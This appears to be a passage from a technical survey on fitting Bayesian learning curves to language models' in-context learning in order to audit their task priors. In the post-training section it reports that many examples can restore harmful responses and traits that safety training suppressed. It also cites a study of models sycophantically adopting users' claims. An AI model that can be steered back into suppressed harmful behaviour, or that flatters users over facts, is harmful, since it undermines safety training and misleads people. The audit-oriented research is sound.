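Arora and colleagues tested the law on GINC, Xie and colleagues' synthetic dataset generated by hidden Markov models. They trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on documents from five such models in equal proportion, so the correct prior was 0.2 for each. They then tested the networks on prompts made of short sequences from one of the five models, and recorded the probability of the correct final token in each sequence. The networks with one or two layers did not learn in context. For the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform.

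The fitted priors were closer to uniform when the sequences were longer. The training mixture was the same in every test, so a parameter that measured only the prior would not have changed with example length. The fits were also worst for the shortest sequences, with a typical error between 3.6% and 7.3% of the average probability at three tokens per example, compared with about 2% at ten tokens. The law thus recovers this prior best when each example is informative. GINC's mixture is uniform, so these tests again did not cover tasks of unequal frequency.

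The fitted K generally rose with sequence length, as expected if longer examples contain more evidence. Similarly, Wakayama and Suzuki found that their regression networks took longer to identify the family of tasks when the examples were noisier.

### Other curves fit about as well

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. The first is a power law, in which the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct answer falls as a power of the number of examples. The second is a power law that levels off at both ends. The third is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples. The table gives the typical error of each as a percentage of the average probability.

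| Curve | Small networks, fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest | Fitted to the first 10%, tested on the rest | Seven language models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-task Bayesian law | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| Logistic in log n | 2.7 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 16.0 |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%. With the first 10%, the plain power law did slightly better on average.

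The language models were post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues gave each model as many examples as its context window would hold, from two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests that safety-trained models should refuse. Most differences between the four curves were not statistically significant. The average also obscures large differences between datasets. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was at most 1.5% on the questionnaires but 35% on the harmful requests. For the smallest Gemma models, the error on the harmful requests was at least 83%. The recovered prior is therefore least reliable for responses to harmful requests, the behaviour most relevant to a safety audit.

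Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. A Bayesian curve and a logistic curve can fit the same answers equally well, which matters to an auditor because only the Bayesian curve contains a prior. The logistic curve has a starting level, a final level, a midpoint and a steepness, none of which is a weight on a task.

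### Relabelled sentiment and the switching point

A stronger test is to raise or lower the supposed prior and see whether the whole learning curve moves as predicted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing the model's internal state as well as its prompt. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the examples were rotated so that each stood for a different sentiment than usual. The ordinary meanings have a high prior and the rotated ones a low prior, so the model starts with the ordinary meanings and switches after enough examples.

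Their model of the log odds on the rotated labels is

L = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m,

and the probability of the rotated label is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Here N is the number of examples and b is the log prior odds. The middle term is the evidence from the examples. In the two-task law it would grow in proportion to N, but earlier studies found that the surprise at each new example falls roughly as a power of its position. Adding up terms proportional to n^(−α) over N examples gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues used the same form for the evidence that a network accumulates during training. If 1 − α is 0.5, the first example adds γ and the sixteenth only about 0.13γ.

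The last term describes activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues computed the vector by subtracting the average activations for the ordinary labels from those for the rotated ones. The number m sets how much of the vector they add, and a negative m steers the model in the opposite direction. They assume that the activations encode the choice between the two labellings along a single direction. If so, a fixed step in that direction adds a fixed amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, just as a change in the prior odds would.

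The model switches when L reaches zero. As long as b + a × m is negative, this happens at

N* = [−(b + a × m)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5, the switch comes after 4², or 16, examples without steering. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds brings it forward to 9 examples, and steering that subtracts 1 delays it to 25. Because each new example adds less evidence than the last, equal changes in the prior log odds no longer move the curve by equal numbers of examples.

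Bigelow and colleagues also tested questionnaires about personality traits and attitudes, in which a model answers yes or no to a series of statements. The table gives the correlations between the formula's predictions and the models' behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit.

| Data | Model | Probabilities | Switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | – |
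| Traits and attitudes that are rare in assistants | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The same | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| The same | Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits that are common in assistants | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | – |

The relabelled sentiment task took many more examples than the questionnaires did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama adopted the rare traits after only a few.

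The formula fits a whole grid of results with only four parameters, which is impressive, but the tests are easier than the correlations suggest. For each dataset, Bigelow and colleagues used 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths, and averaged the probabilities over 100 prompts at each combination. In each round of testing, they held out up to three neighbouring steering strengths at every context length, so the formula only had to interpolate between strengths for which it had complete learning curves. It did not have to predict results for long prompts from short ones, as an auditor would want. On the questionnaires, the probability also stayed near 1 over much of the grid, where any rising curve would fit. Predicting the switching points is the harder test, but a correlation would still be high if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

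Averaging may also explain part of the power law. In the earlier case with outputs A and B, every example carried full weight, yet the averaged curve flattened because some prompts contained more evidence than others. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than raw data. A value of 1 − α below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model discounts later examples within a single prompt.

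### Does the offset deserve the name "prior"?

The parameter b is the log odds when there are no examples and no steering. The best reason to call it a prior is that steering shifts the log odds by about the same amount at every context length, and evidence adds to the shifted value, although other things can also produce a constant offset.

Ordinary mistakes can inflate the estimated prior. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested sentiment labels with swapped meanings on eight small models. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly. It gave the other 9.6% the label that would be correct under the swapped meanings, although nothing in the prompt suggested a swap. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives an offset of log(0.096/0.904), or about −2.2, which implies a prior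 of almost 10% on swapped labels. The true prior could be a thousand times smaller. The law of Arora and colleagues accounts for mistakes better, because Q can represent the error rate. The start of the curve then contains almost no information about the prior, so we have to estimate it from the crossing point and the slope.

A bias toward particular answers is harder to rule out. If the answer identifies the task, doubling the odds of an answer has the same effect at every context length as doubling the prior odds of its task. In the questionnaires, the expected answer is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general bias toward "yes" largely cancels out. But b would still include a trained tendency not to endorse unpleasant statements.

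Tasks with noisy answers can separate a task prior from an answer preference, as with the coin flips, because enough examples outweigh the prior but not the preference. If the target task gives the expected answer only 80% of the time, doubling the prior odds of that task shifts the learning curve to the left but leaves its final level at 0.80. Doubling the odds of the answer raises the final level to 0.89.

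The sentiment task has three labels, but the formula covers only two alternatives. A model with no preference among the labels gives each a probability of one third, so the log odds of the rotated label are −0.7, which looks like a mild preference for the ordinary meanings.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, which differed between datasets. Beyond that range, steering no longer behaved like a prior. The probability on the questionnaires drifted back towards 0.5, even after many examples, whereas an ever stronger prior would have pushed it towards 0 or 1. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour.

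An auditor can test whether the fitted prior is the model's actual prior by fitting the curve to contexts with at least one example, then using it to predict the model's forecast with none. If the fitted prior also stays the same when the examples become longer or clearer, it is less likely to come from a mistake or an artefact of the curve. In Arora and colleagues' results on GINC, it stays only roughly the same.

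### When a few examples are not enough

Learning curves also help explain conflicting results on swapped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that models the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cannot override the meanings of labels, but his main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, so it would be zero for any model. His other results look more like a learning curve that is halfway up. On the two sets of film reviews, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points after one contrary example and by more than 40 after eight, when about half of the model's answers followed the swapped labels. In the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, the same model did adopt rotated labels with up to 128 examples.

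Other studies disagree in the same way. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), examples alone worked very poorly on a navigation task with its yes and no labels swapped, while fine-tuning did much better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned tasks with flipped labels from examples, and several gained more as examples were added. The learning curves could rise at different numbers of examples for different tasks and models. A failure after eight examples is therefore weak evidence that the prior gives a task no weight. Only a curve that stays flat over a wide range of example counts would suggest that, and even then the model may instead be unable to perform the task.

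### How post-training moves the curve

If post-training lowers only the prior on a behaviour, the learning curve should shift right and keep its slope and final level. If post-training damages the model's knowledge of the behaviour, the curve should become flatter or level off lower. Arora and colleagues used this difference to study small networks and a commercial model.

They first fine-tuned their GINC networks on documents from just one of the five hidden Markov models. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted prior but not the networks' knowledge of each source. Past a certain amount, the prior abruptly concentrated on the favoured source, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. With enough fine-tuning, the networks also gave lower probabilities to correct tokens from the other four sources.

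Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, had a broader effect: it changed the token probabilities for all five sources and even lowered them for the favoured one. As training went on, all four curves fitted worse. So whether post-training changes the prior or the knowledge depends on both the method and the amount of training.

They then fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The fitted prior on harmful answers and undesirable traits was lower in the post-trained version, but with enough examples the fitted posterior still approached one. They conclude that post-training reduced the prior probability of these behaviours but not the model's ability to learn them from examples. A long run of examples can bring back behaviour that post-training made rare because, under the two-task law, the number of examples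 needed grows only with the logarithm of the suppression.

The detailed fits are less tidy than this conclusion.

| Dataset | K before | K after | Probability of a correct example under its own task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
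| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Factual statements | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

If post-training had changed only the prior, K and the probabilities would have stayed the same. But K fell by more than half on the three personality questionnaires and more than doubled on the harmful requests, where the final level of the curve also fell by more than half. Post-training therefore changed more than the prior, although the return of the suppressed behaviour after many examples is still good evidence that the model had not lost it. These changes don't show whether the slope rose or fell, because the slope also depends on Q.

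Under an idealised account, post-training causes a shift that looks like a change in the prior. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) starts from the same optimum as Fan, in which a difference in reward shifts the log odds between two answers. If that difference does not depend on the examples in the prompt, the shift is the same at every context length.

In their experiments, they also fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side by default. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. A very low prior on the other side could explain this, if one instruction was too little evidence to overcome it. But the models also became worse at identifying which answer expressed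 a given perspective, and a prior over which perspective to adopt should not affect that.

A little fine-tuning on identification questions alone reversed the loss in the Llama models, raising both abilities from nearly zero to above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Random guessing would have scored about 25% on identification, because a question counted as correct only if the model succeeded for both perspectives. A score near zero therefore suggests that the models gave the trained side's answer to both versions of the question. They may have acquired a habit of answering this way without losing the underlying knowledge. Dierking and colleagues caution that the identification and instruction prompts were worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

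Making these distinctions requires results at more than one context length. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained Gemma and Qwen models had a higher log loss than their base models in all 50 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks that require learning from examples. However, they averaged over the number of examples, so a learning curve that shifted right and one that flattened would give similar results.

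Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, met the same difficulty with newer models. They added a claim to a factual question and measured how often the model adopted it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claims 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the claims, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. They point out that a model that holds its first answer more firmly would change it less often, whoever made the claim.

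Log odds allow a rough check of this explanation. The more credible source raised them by about 0.3 for Opus and 2.6 for Sonnet. If the two models differed only in how firmly they held their first answers, the increases should have been similar. So Opus seems to give the source's credibility less weight, although the firmness of its answers varying more between questions could produce the same pattern. Stating a source's past accuracy gives a more gradual scale, and all four models that Shapira and colleagues tested adopted the source's claims more often as the stated accuracy rose. An auditor could vary stated accuracy instead of the number of examples.

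### Text without a simple curve

A learning curve requires examples that each add a similar amount of evidence for the same task, which ordinary text rarely provides. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. One sentence could change the rating a lot and the next hardly at all, so the ratings don't follow a smooth function of the number of sentences.

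Steering also shifted these paths, but it affected several beliefs at once. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the side effects were larger for emotions that the model rated similarly. If steering only gave more prior weight to one of several exclusive alternatives, it would lower all the others by the same factor. A story can be both sad and angry, so the ratings need not follow this pattern. Still, an auditor who treats steering as a change in the prior on one task should check related tasks as well, because the two-task formula groups all other tasks into a single alternative and would not show uneven changes among them.

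## Comparing tasks with ambiguous examples

Fitting a learning curve takes forecasts at many context lengths. If an auditor only wants to compare two tasks, one length can be enough. The auditor writes a prompt whose examples fit both tasks equally well, then tests the model on items where the tasks disagree. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of task A against task B after examples D are

P(A | D)/P(B | D) = [P(A)/P(B)] × [P(D | A)/P(D | B)].

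When both tasks fit the examples equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many examples the prompt contains. The examples still help because they rule out most other tasks.

Suppose a prompt contains eight positive reviews labelled 1 and eight negative reviews labelled 0. All the positive reviews end in an exclamation mark and all the negative ones in a full stop, so the label could depend on sentiment or on punctuation. The auditor tests the model on 50 reviews in which the two cues conflict, half positive with a full stop and half negative with an exclamation mark. Each review gets its own prompt so that earlier answers don't act as further examples. The model follows sentiment 40 times and punctuation 10 times.

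### From answers to odds

If the model samples a rule from its posterior each time, these answers imply prior odds of 4:1 in favour of sentiment, with a 95% interval of about 2:1 to 8:1. If the model always chooses the more likely rule, the answers show only that sentiment ranks above punctuation. Such a model should follow sentiment on all 50 items whether the odds are 1.1:1 or 1,000:1, so the ten exceptions would have to come from differences between the items.

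Answer probabilities help to tell these cases apart. The table shows three models that could all follow sentiment 40 times.

| Probability of the label that fits sentiment | Expected count if the model samples | Count if it gives its top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on every item | 40 | 50 |
| 0.55 on 40 items, 0.45 on ten | 27 | 40 |
| 0.99 on 40 items, 0.01 on ten | 40 | 40 |

The first model has odds of 4:1. The second has odds close to even, and reaches 40 only because it always gives its top answer. The third is nearly certain on every item, so no single odds value describes it. It may be misreading the sentiment of ten reviews.

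The model's mistakes make the odds look closer to even than they are. If it picks a rule and gives the wrong label 10% of the time, true odds of 7:1 produce the same 40 answers out of 50. The auditor can estimate the error rate from extra items on which both rules agree.

It also helps to count the two kinds of conflicting item separately. The rule "label 1 only if the review is positive and ends in an exclamation mark" also fits all 16 examples. It gives 0 on every conflicting item, so it agrees with sentiment on 25 of the 50 and with punctuation on the other 25. A model with no preference between sentiment and punctuation would get the same totals, and so would a model that always answers 0.

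### When the likelihoods do not cancel

One rule may fit the examples better than the auditor intended. A label of 1 goes more naturally with "positive" than with "negative", which gives the sentiment rule an advantage in the prompt above. Swapping the labels turns this into a disadvantage. Suppose the model follows sentiment only 30 times out of 50 after the swap, for odds of 1.5:1. If the labels raise the log odds in one arrangement by as much as they lower them in the other, averaging the two log odds cancels their effect. The prior odds are then the square root of 4 × 1.5, or about 2.4:1.

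This counterbalancing should also cover the order of the examples and the number of examples with each label. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists biases towards the most frequent label, the most recent examples and common tokens as known sources of instability. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) classes sensitivity to order and format, along with preferences based on a model's prior knowledge, as "instinctive shortcuts". Of these, only the preferences between tasks belong to the task prior.

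Counterbalancing cannot remove an advantage that is the same in every arrangement. Suppose the model assigns each label a probability of 0.95 under the sentiment rule but 0.90 under the punctuation rule, perhaps because it detects punctuation less reliably. Over 16 examples, this multiplies the odds on sentiment by (0.95/0.90)¹⁶, or about 2.4. The auditor can detect the problem by changing the number of ambiguous examples. If the odds stay at 4:1 with 4, 8 and 16 examples, the likelihoods probably cancel. If the log odds change linearly with the number of examples, the line's value at zero examples gives the prior, as with a learning curve.

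How the examples are chosen also affects the comparison. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a program outputs numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd, and all end in 3. If the program draws at random from the numbers that fit its rule, a rule that covers |h| numbers gives n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. Fifty numbers are odd and ten end in 3, so these four examples favour "ends in 3" by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. But if someone chooses the numbers without regard to the rule and then labels them as fitting it, both rules give the labels a probability of 1, and the likelihoods cancel. A labelled list of inputs is therefore safer for an audit than a list of a rule's outputs.

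Another difficulty is that examples can favour a fixed rule over a rule with adjustable parameters that includes it as a special case. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of five heads and five tails a probability of 1/1,024. A coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior, gives the same sequence a probability of 1/2,772, averaged over all biases. The sequence is therefore 2.7 times as probable under the fair coin, even though the unknown coin might also be fair.

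Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found this effect in trained transformers. Half of their training sequences came from first-order Markov chains and half from third-order chains, in which each symbol depends on the previous three. A third-order chain can therefore imitate any first-order chain. On a new first-order sequence, the network predicted from pairs of symbols instead of longer strings. The two families were equally common in training, so the training mixture contained no prior preference for simple rules. An auditor who assumed that the likelihoods cancelled would have wrongly reported one. Networks trained only on higher-order chains did not switch to the simpler statistics, so the architecture alone does not explain the preference.

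### Tests on language models

Early work on ambiguous prompts mostly measured how well models resolve the ambiguity. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark of six tasks in which every sentence has two features that could explain its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. In one test, people and models saw one example of each class, an instruction with the relevant category blanked out, and a third sentence to label. The researchers randomised the order of the examples and the meaning of the labels, and used 720 prompts per model.

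People and many of the models averaged about 50%, the same as guessing. This average can hide a preference, because a learner that always follows one feature of a pair scores 100% on one task and 0% on the other when tested on conflicting sentences. People did score 100% when the hidden feature was negation, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, may find negation especially salient.

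With up to 20 examples, all the models did worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and then answers perfectly. Fine-tuning the base GPT-3 model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks greatly improved its accuracy on the other two, but fine-tuning on unambiguous versions of the same prompts did not help. A model's score on such a benchmark therefore depends on how it has learned to use examples as well as on its prior.

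Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured the preferences themselves. Their prompts contained 16 examples that fit two features equally well, with balanced labels in random order. They then tested each model on 1,200 conflicting items and corrected for its general preference for one label. Their measure is the share of test items on which the model's answer f(x) matches feature h:

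h-accuracy = (1/|T|) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)],

where the sum runs over the test set T, and 1[ ] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The accuracies of the two features add up to one. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the first feature in each pair.

| Features compared | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment against final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
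| Sentiment against source of the review | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, against genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer to a question against its first word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| Toxicity of a comment against gender mentioned | 47.9 | 45.9 |

The instruction-tuned model more often followed the features that the original datasets label. Si and colleagues suggest that its tuning may have included similar tasks, though the two models also differed in pretraining data.

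These figures rank the features but do not give odds, because both models ran at a temperature of 0. If we treat 99.1% as a sampling frequency anyway, the odds on sentiment against punctuation would be about 110:1. Si and colleagues then replaced half of the examples with ones that fit only punctuation. Eight such examples would cancel odds of 110:1 if each favoured punctuation by a factor of 1.8, yet the instruction-tuned model followed punctuation only 2% of the time. After the same change for the source of the review, the model followed the source 99.3% of the time, up from 7.6%. Either the prior odds against punctuation were far higher than 110:1, or the model got very little evidence from punctuation.

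In a later study with a newer model, GPT-4, Deora and colleagues used strings of five to seven bits with labels that fit two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. On 50 prompts that ended with a string on which the rules disagreed, GPT-4's top answer consistently followed the copying rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, GPT-4 agreed more often with that rule. This result again only ranks the rules, and the ranking may partly reflect how many rules of each kind there are. Seven bits allow seven copying rules and 35 majority rules, so a prior that gave the two families equal total weight would still give each copying rule five times the weight of each majority rule.

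Padmanabhan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four smaller or older models on 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities. Without further information, the models did not strongly favour the narrowest rule. When the prompt listed properties of each number, such as being odd or ending in 3, GPT-4o's answers in the number game closely matched people's. Naming the candidate rules in a prompt can therefore change the preference the auditor is trying to measure.

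### A probe with many small datasets

Ambiguous examples compare specific rules, whereas *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learner favours a whole class of rules, those that depend only on the state of some underlying system. The paper defines a "world model" as a set of possible states and a map φ from each input to its state. In its lattice task, an agent starts at one end of a line of two to five positions. An input is a sequence of moves, and its state is the agent's final position. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" both leave the agent where it started, so they have the same state.

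For tasks with two possible outputs, the inductive bias probe works as follows. It assigns 0 or 1 to each state at random, labels a small set of inputs accordingly, and trains the learner on them. The learner then labels new inputs. The probe repeats this with many datasets and computes two scores. If m_D(x) is the answer to input x after learning from dataset D, the scores are

R-IB = E[ 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

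D-IB = 1 − E[ 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ],

where E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the learner respects states by giving the same answer to inputs that share one. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states by giving different answers to inputs that don't. Both are necessary, since a learner that always answers 1 respects every state but distinguishes none. Because the outputs are random, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same answer about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

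A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only functions of the state would have a perfect R-IB on every dataset. The scores do not give the prior's weights on individual tasks.

All but one of the results below come from fine-tuning, which is a different learning process from in-context learning and may have a different prior.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in lattice sequences and in games of Othello, where the state is the board. Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the lattice with five positions and over 99% of the time in Othello. The researchers then fine-tuned each network separately on each of 100 datasets of 100 examples.

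| Network after fine-tuning | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Pretrained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained Mamba-2 (a state-space model) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The pretrained networks thus had limited biases towards the true state, even though their predictions were nearly perfect. They seemed to group boards partly by which moves were legal. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap. The gap makes sense given their training, because predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal, not the whole board.

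For the orbital experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of future positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe used 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. Because these outputs are continuous, the probe measured the average squared difference between answers instead of testing whether they were equal. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

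They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, such as force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. When they ran the search on a simple predictor with access to the true state, they found Newton's law in all five samples.

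Only one of their experiments put the data in the prompt. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet at 450 time steps and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. The prompt did not identify these values as forces. Across five solar systems, most predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong, though simpler than those from the fine-tuned network. This is weak evidence about the models' priors, because the poor predictions may come from failing to identify the quantity or from errors in writing out 450 numbers. They also did not compute the probe's scores for these models, because running the full probe would have been too expensive.

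### Does the probe measure what the network learned?

Fine-tuning may damage the knowledge that the probe is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and fitted only a linear map from its internal activations to the force. The correlation between the results and the inverse-square law was above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning had caused the network to discard information about speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning instead gave high accuracy even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics.

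Vafa and colleagues had already argued that finding a quantity in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The orbital network may therefore contain information about force and still not rely on it when learning a new task. Neither method is enough to audit in-context learning, because one changes the weights and the other does not measure what the network does with new examples.

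The verdict also depends on the world model the researcher proposes. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions they could see. Networks that saw 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbital ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but force less well (about 0.9). The reverse was true of networks that saw only two positions, with an R² of 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's account of the orbits because it has learned Kepler's, which describes them as ellipses.

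Liu and colleagues also traced part of the original failure to Vafa and colleagues' encoding of position, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The network had only partly learned which tokens were close together. These findings come from reading activations, not from the inductive bias probe, so they don't show that the original network had learned Kepler's account. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to specify a world model in advance. Their test for legal moves provides a way to compare alternatives, but only those that someone has thought of.

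The scores also depend on the size of the dataset. For the Othello transformer, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Some of the rise in D-IB is expected, because few examples give any learner little basis for different answers. The fall in R-IB means that the network increasingly distinguished between inputs that shared a board, which a prior restricted to functions of the board would not allow. A single score for the network's bias is therefore arbitrary unless it is reported with the dataset size.

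Random labels may also be a poor test of useful knowledge. In the Othello results above, the transformer without pretraining scored at least as well as the pretrained one on both measures. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. A network could favour natural functions of the board, such as piece counts, without being especially good at learning arbitrary ones. Vafa and colleagues can reply that, across architectures, better scores went with better performance on three such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

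An auditor can avoid the problem of fine-tuning by running a small version of the probe in prompts. With five lattice positions, for example, each prompt could list a few dozen move sequences, with labels assigned at random to the final positions. 100 such prompts would be enough for rough estimates of both scores. The auditor could also test whether the model groups positions by their legal moves. The agent can move either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, so the examples could label position 2 as 1 and both ends of the line as 0, and leave out positions 3 and 4. A model that groups positions this way would answer 1 for the missing positions, whereas one that treats each position separately would have no basis for choosing either label.

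## Predicting responses to unfamiliar instructions

A recovered prior is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in cases the auditor hasn't tested. The hardest cases are out-of-distribution instructions, which describe tasks that were rare or absent in training.

An instruction is evidence about the task, just as examples are, but it is imperfect because people make slips and misquote famous puzzles. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000:1 in favour of a familiar puzzle over an altered version, and someone who wants the altered version is 100 times more likely to write the prompt's wording than someone who wants the familiar one. The posterior odds are then 10:1 in favour of the familiar puzzle, so the model takes the wording into account but still solves the familiar puzzle, even if the user wants the altered one.

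If models behave this way, their errors on rare tasks should be biased towards common tasks or common outputs. Rarer tasks should also need more examples, because the examples have to outweigh a lower prior probability. If the prior assigns a task zero probability, the model should settle on the familiar task that best fits the evidence, however many examples the prompt contains.

### Errors on rare tasks

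*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) made an influential early case that such errors follow from training on next-word prediction. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on 11 simple tasks.

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

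P(input | output) × P(output).

When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other output, so it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. But a network's estimate of this factor is noisy, so several outputs remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues expected more noise on rare tasks, because the network has seen fewer examples of them.

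"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. With a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

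Small differences in frequency also mattered. Versions of Pig Latin, a children's word game, differ in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. In a large text collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". Models tended to translate sentences more accurately into the more frequent versions, and the version had a significant effect on accuracy in every model except Llama 3.

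The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy. In a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". For ciphers with rare shifts, it often produced famous quotations, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

These errors suggest a prior over outputs. With a prior over tasks, the model would instead carry out the common task correctly when asked for the rare one.

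| Instruction | Correct answer | Answer to the common task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode "Efmk tqdq" with a shift of 12 | Stay here | Rszx gdqd (a shift of 13) |
| Join the second letters of prequel, leaping, ascetic, splurge, policed, invader, edifice | RESPOND | PLASPIE (first letters) |
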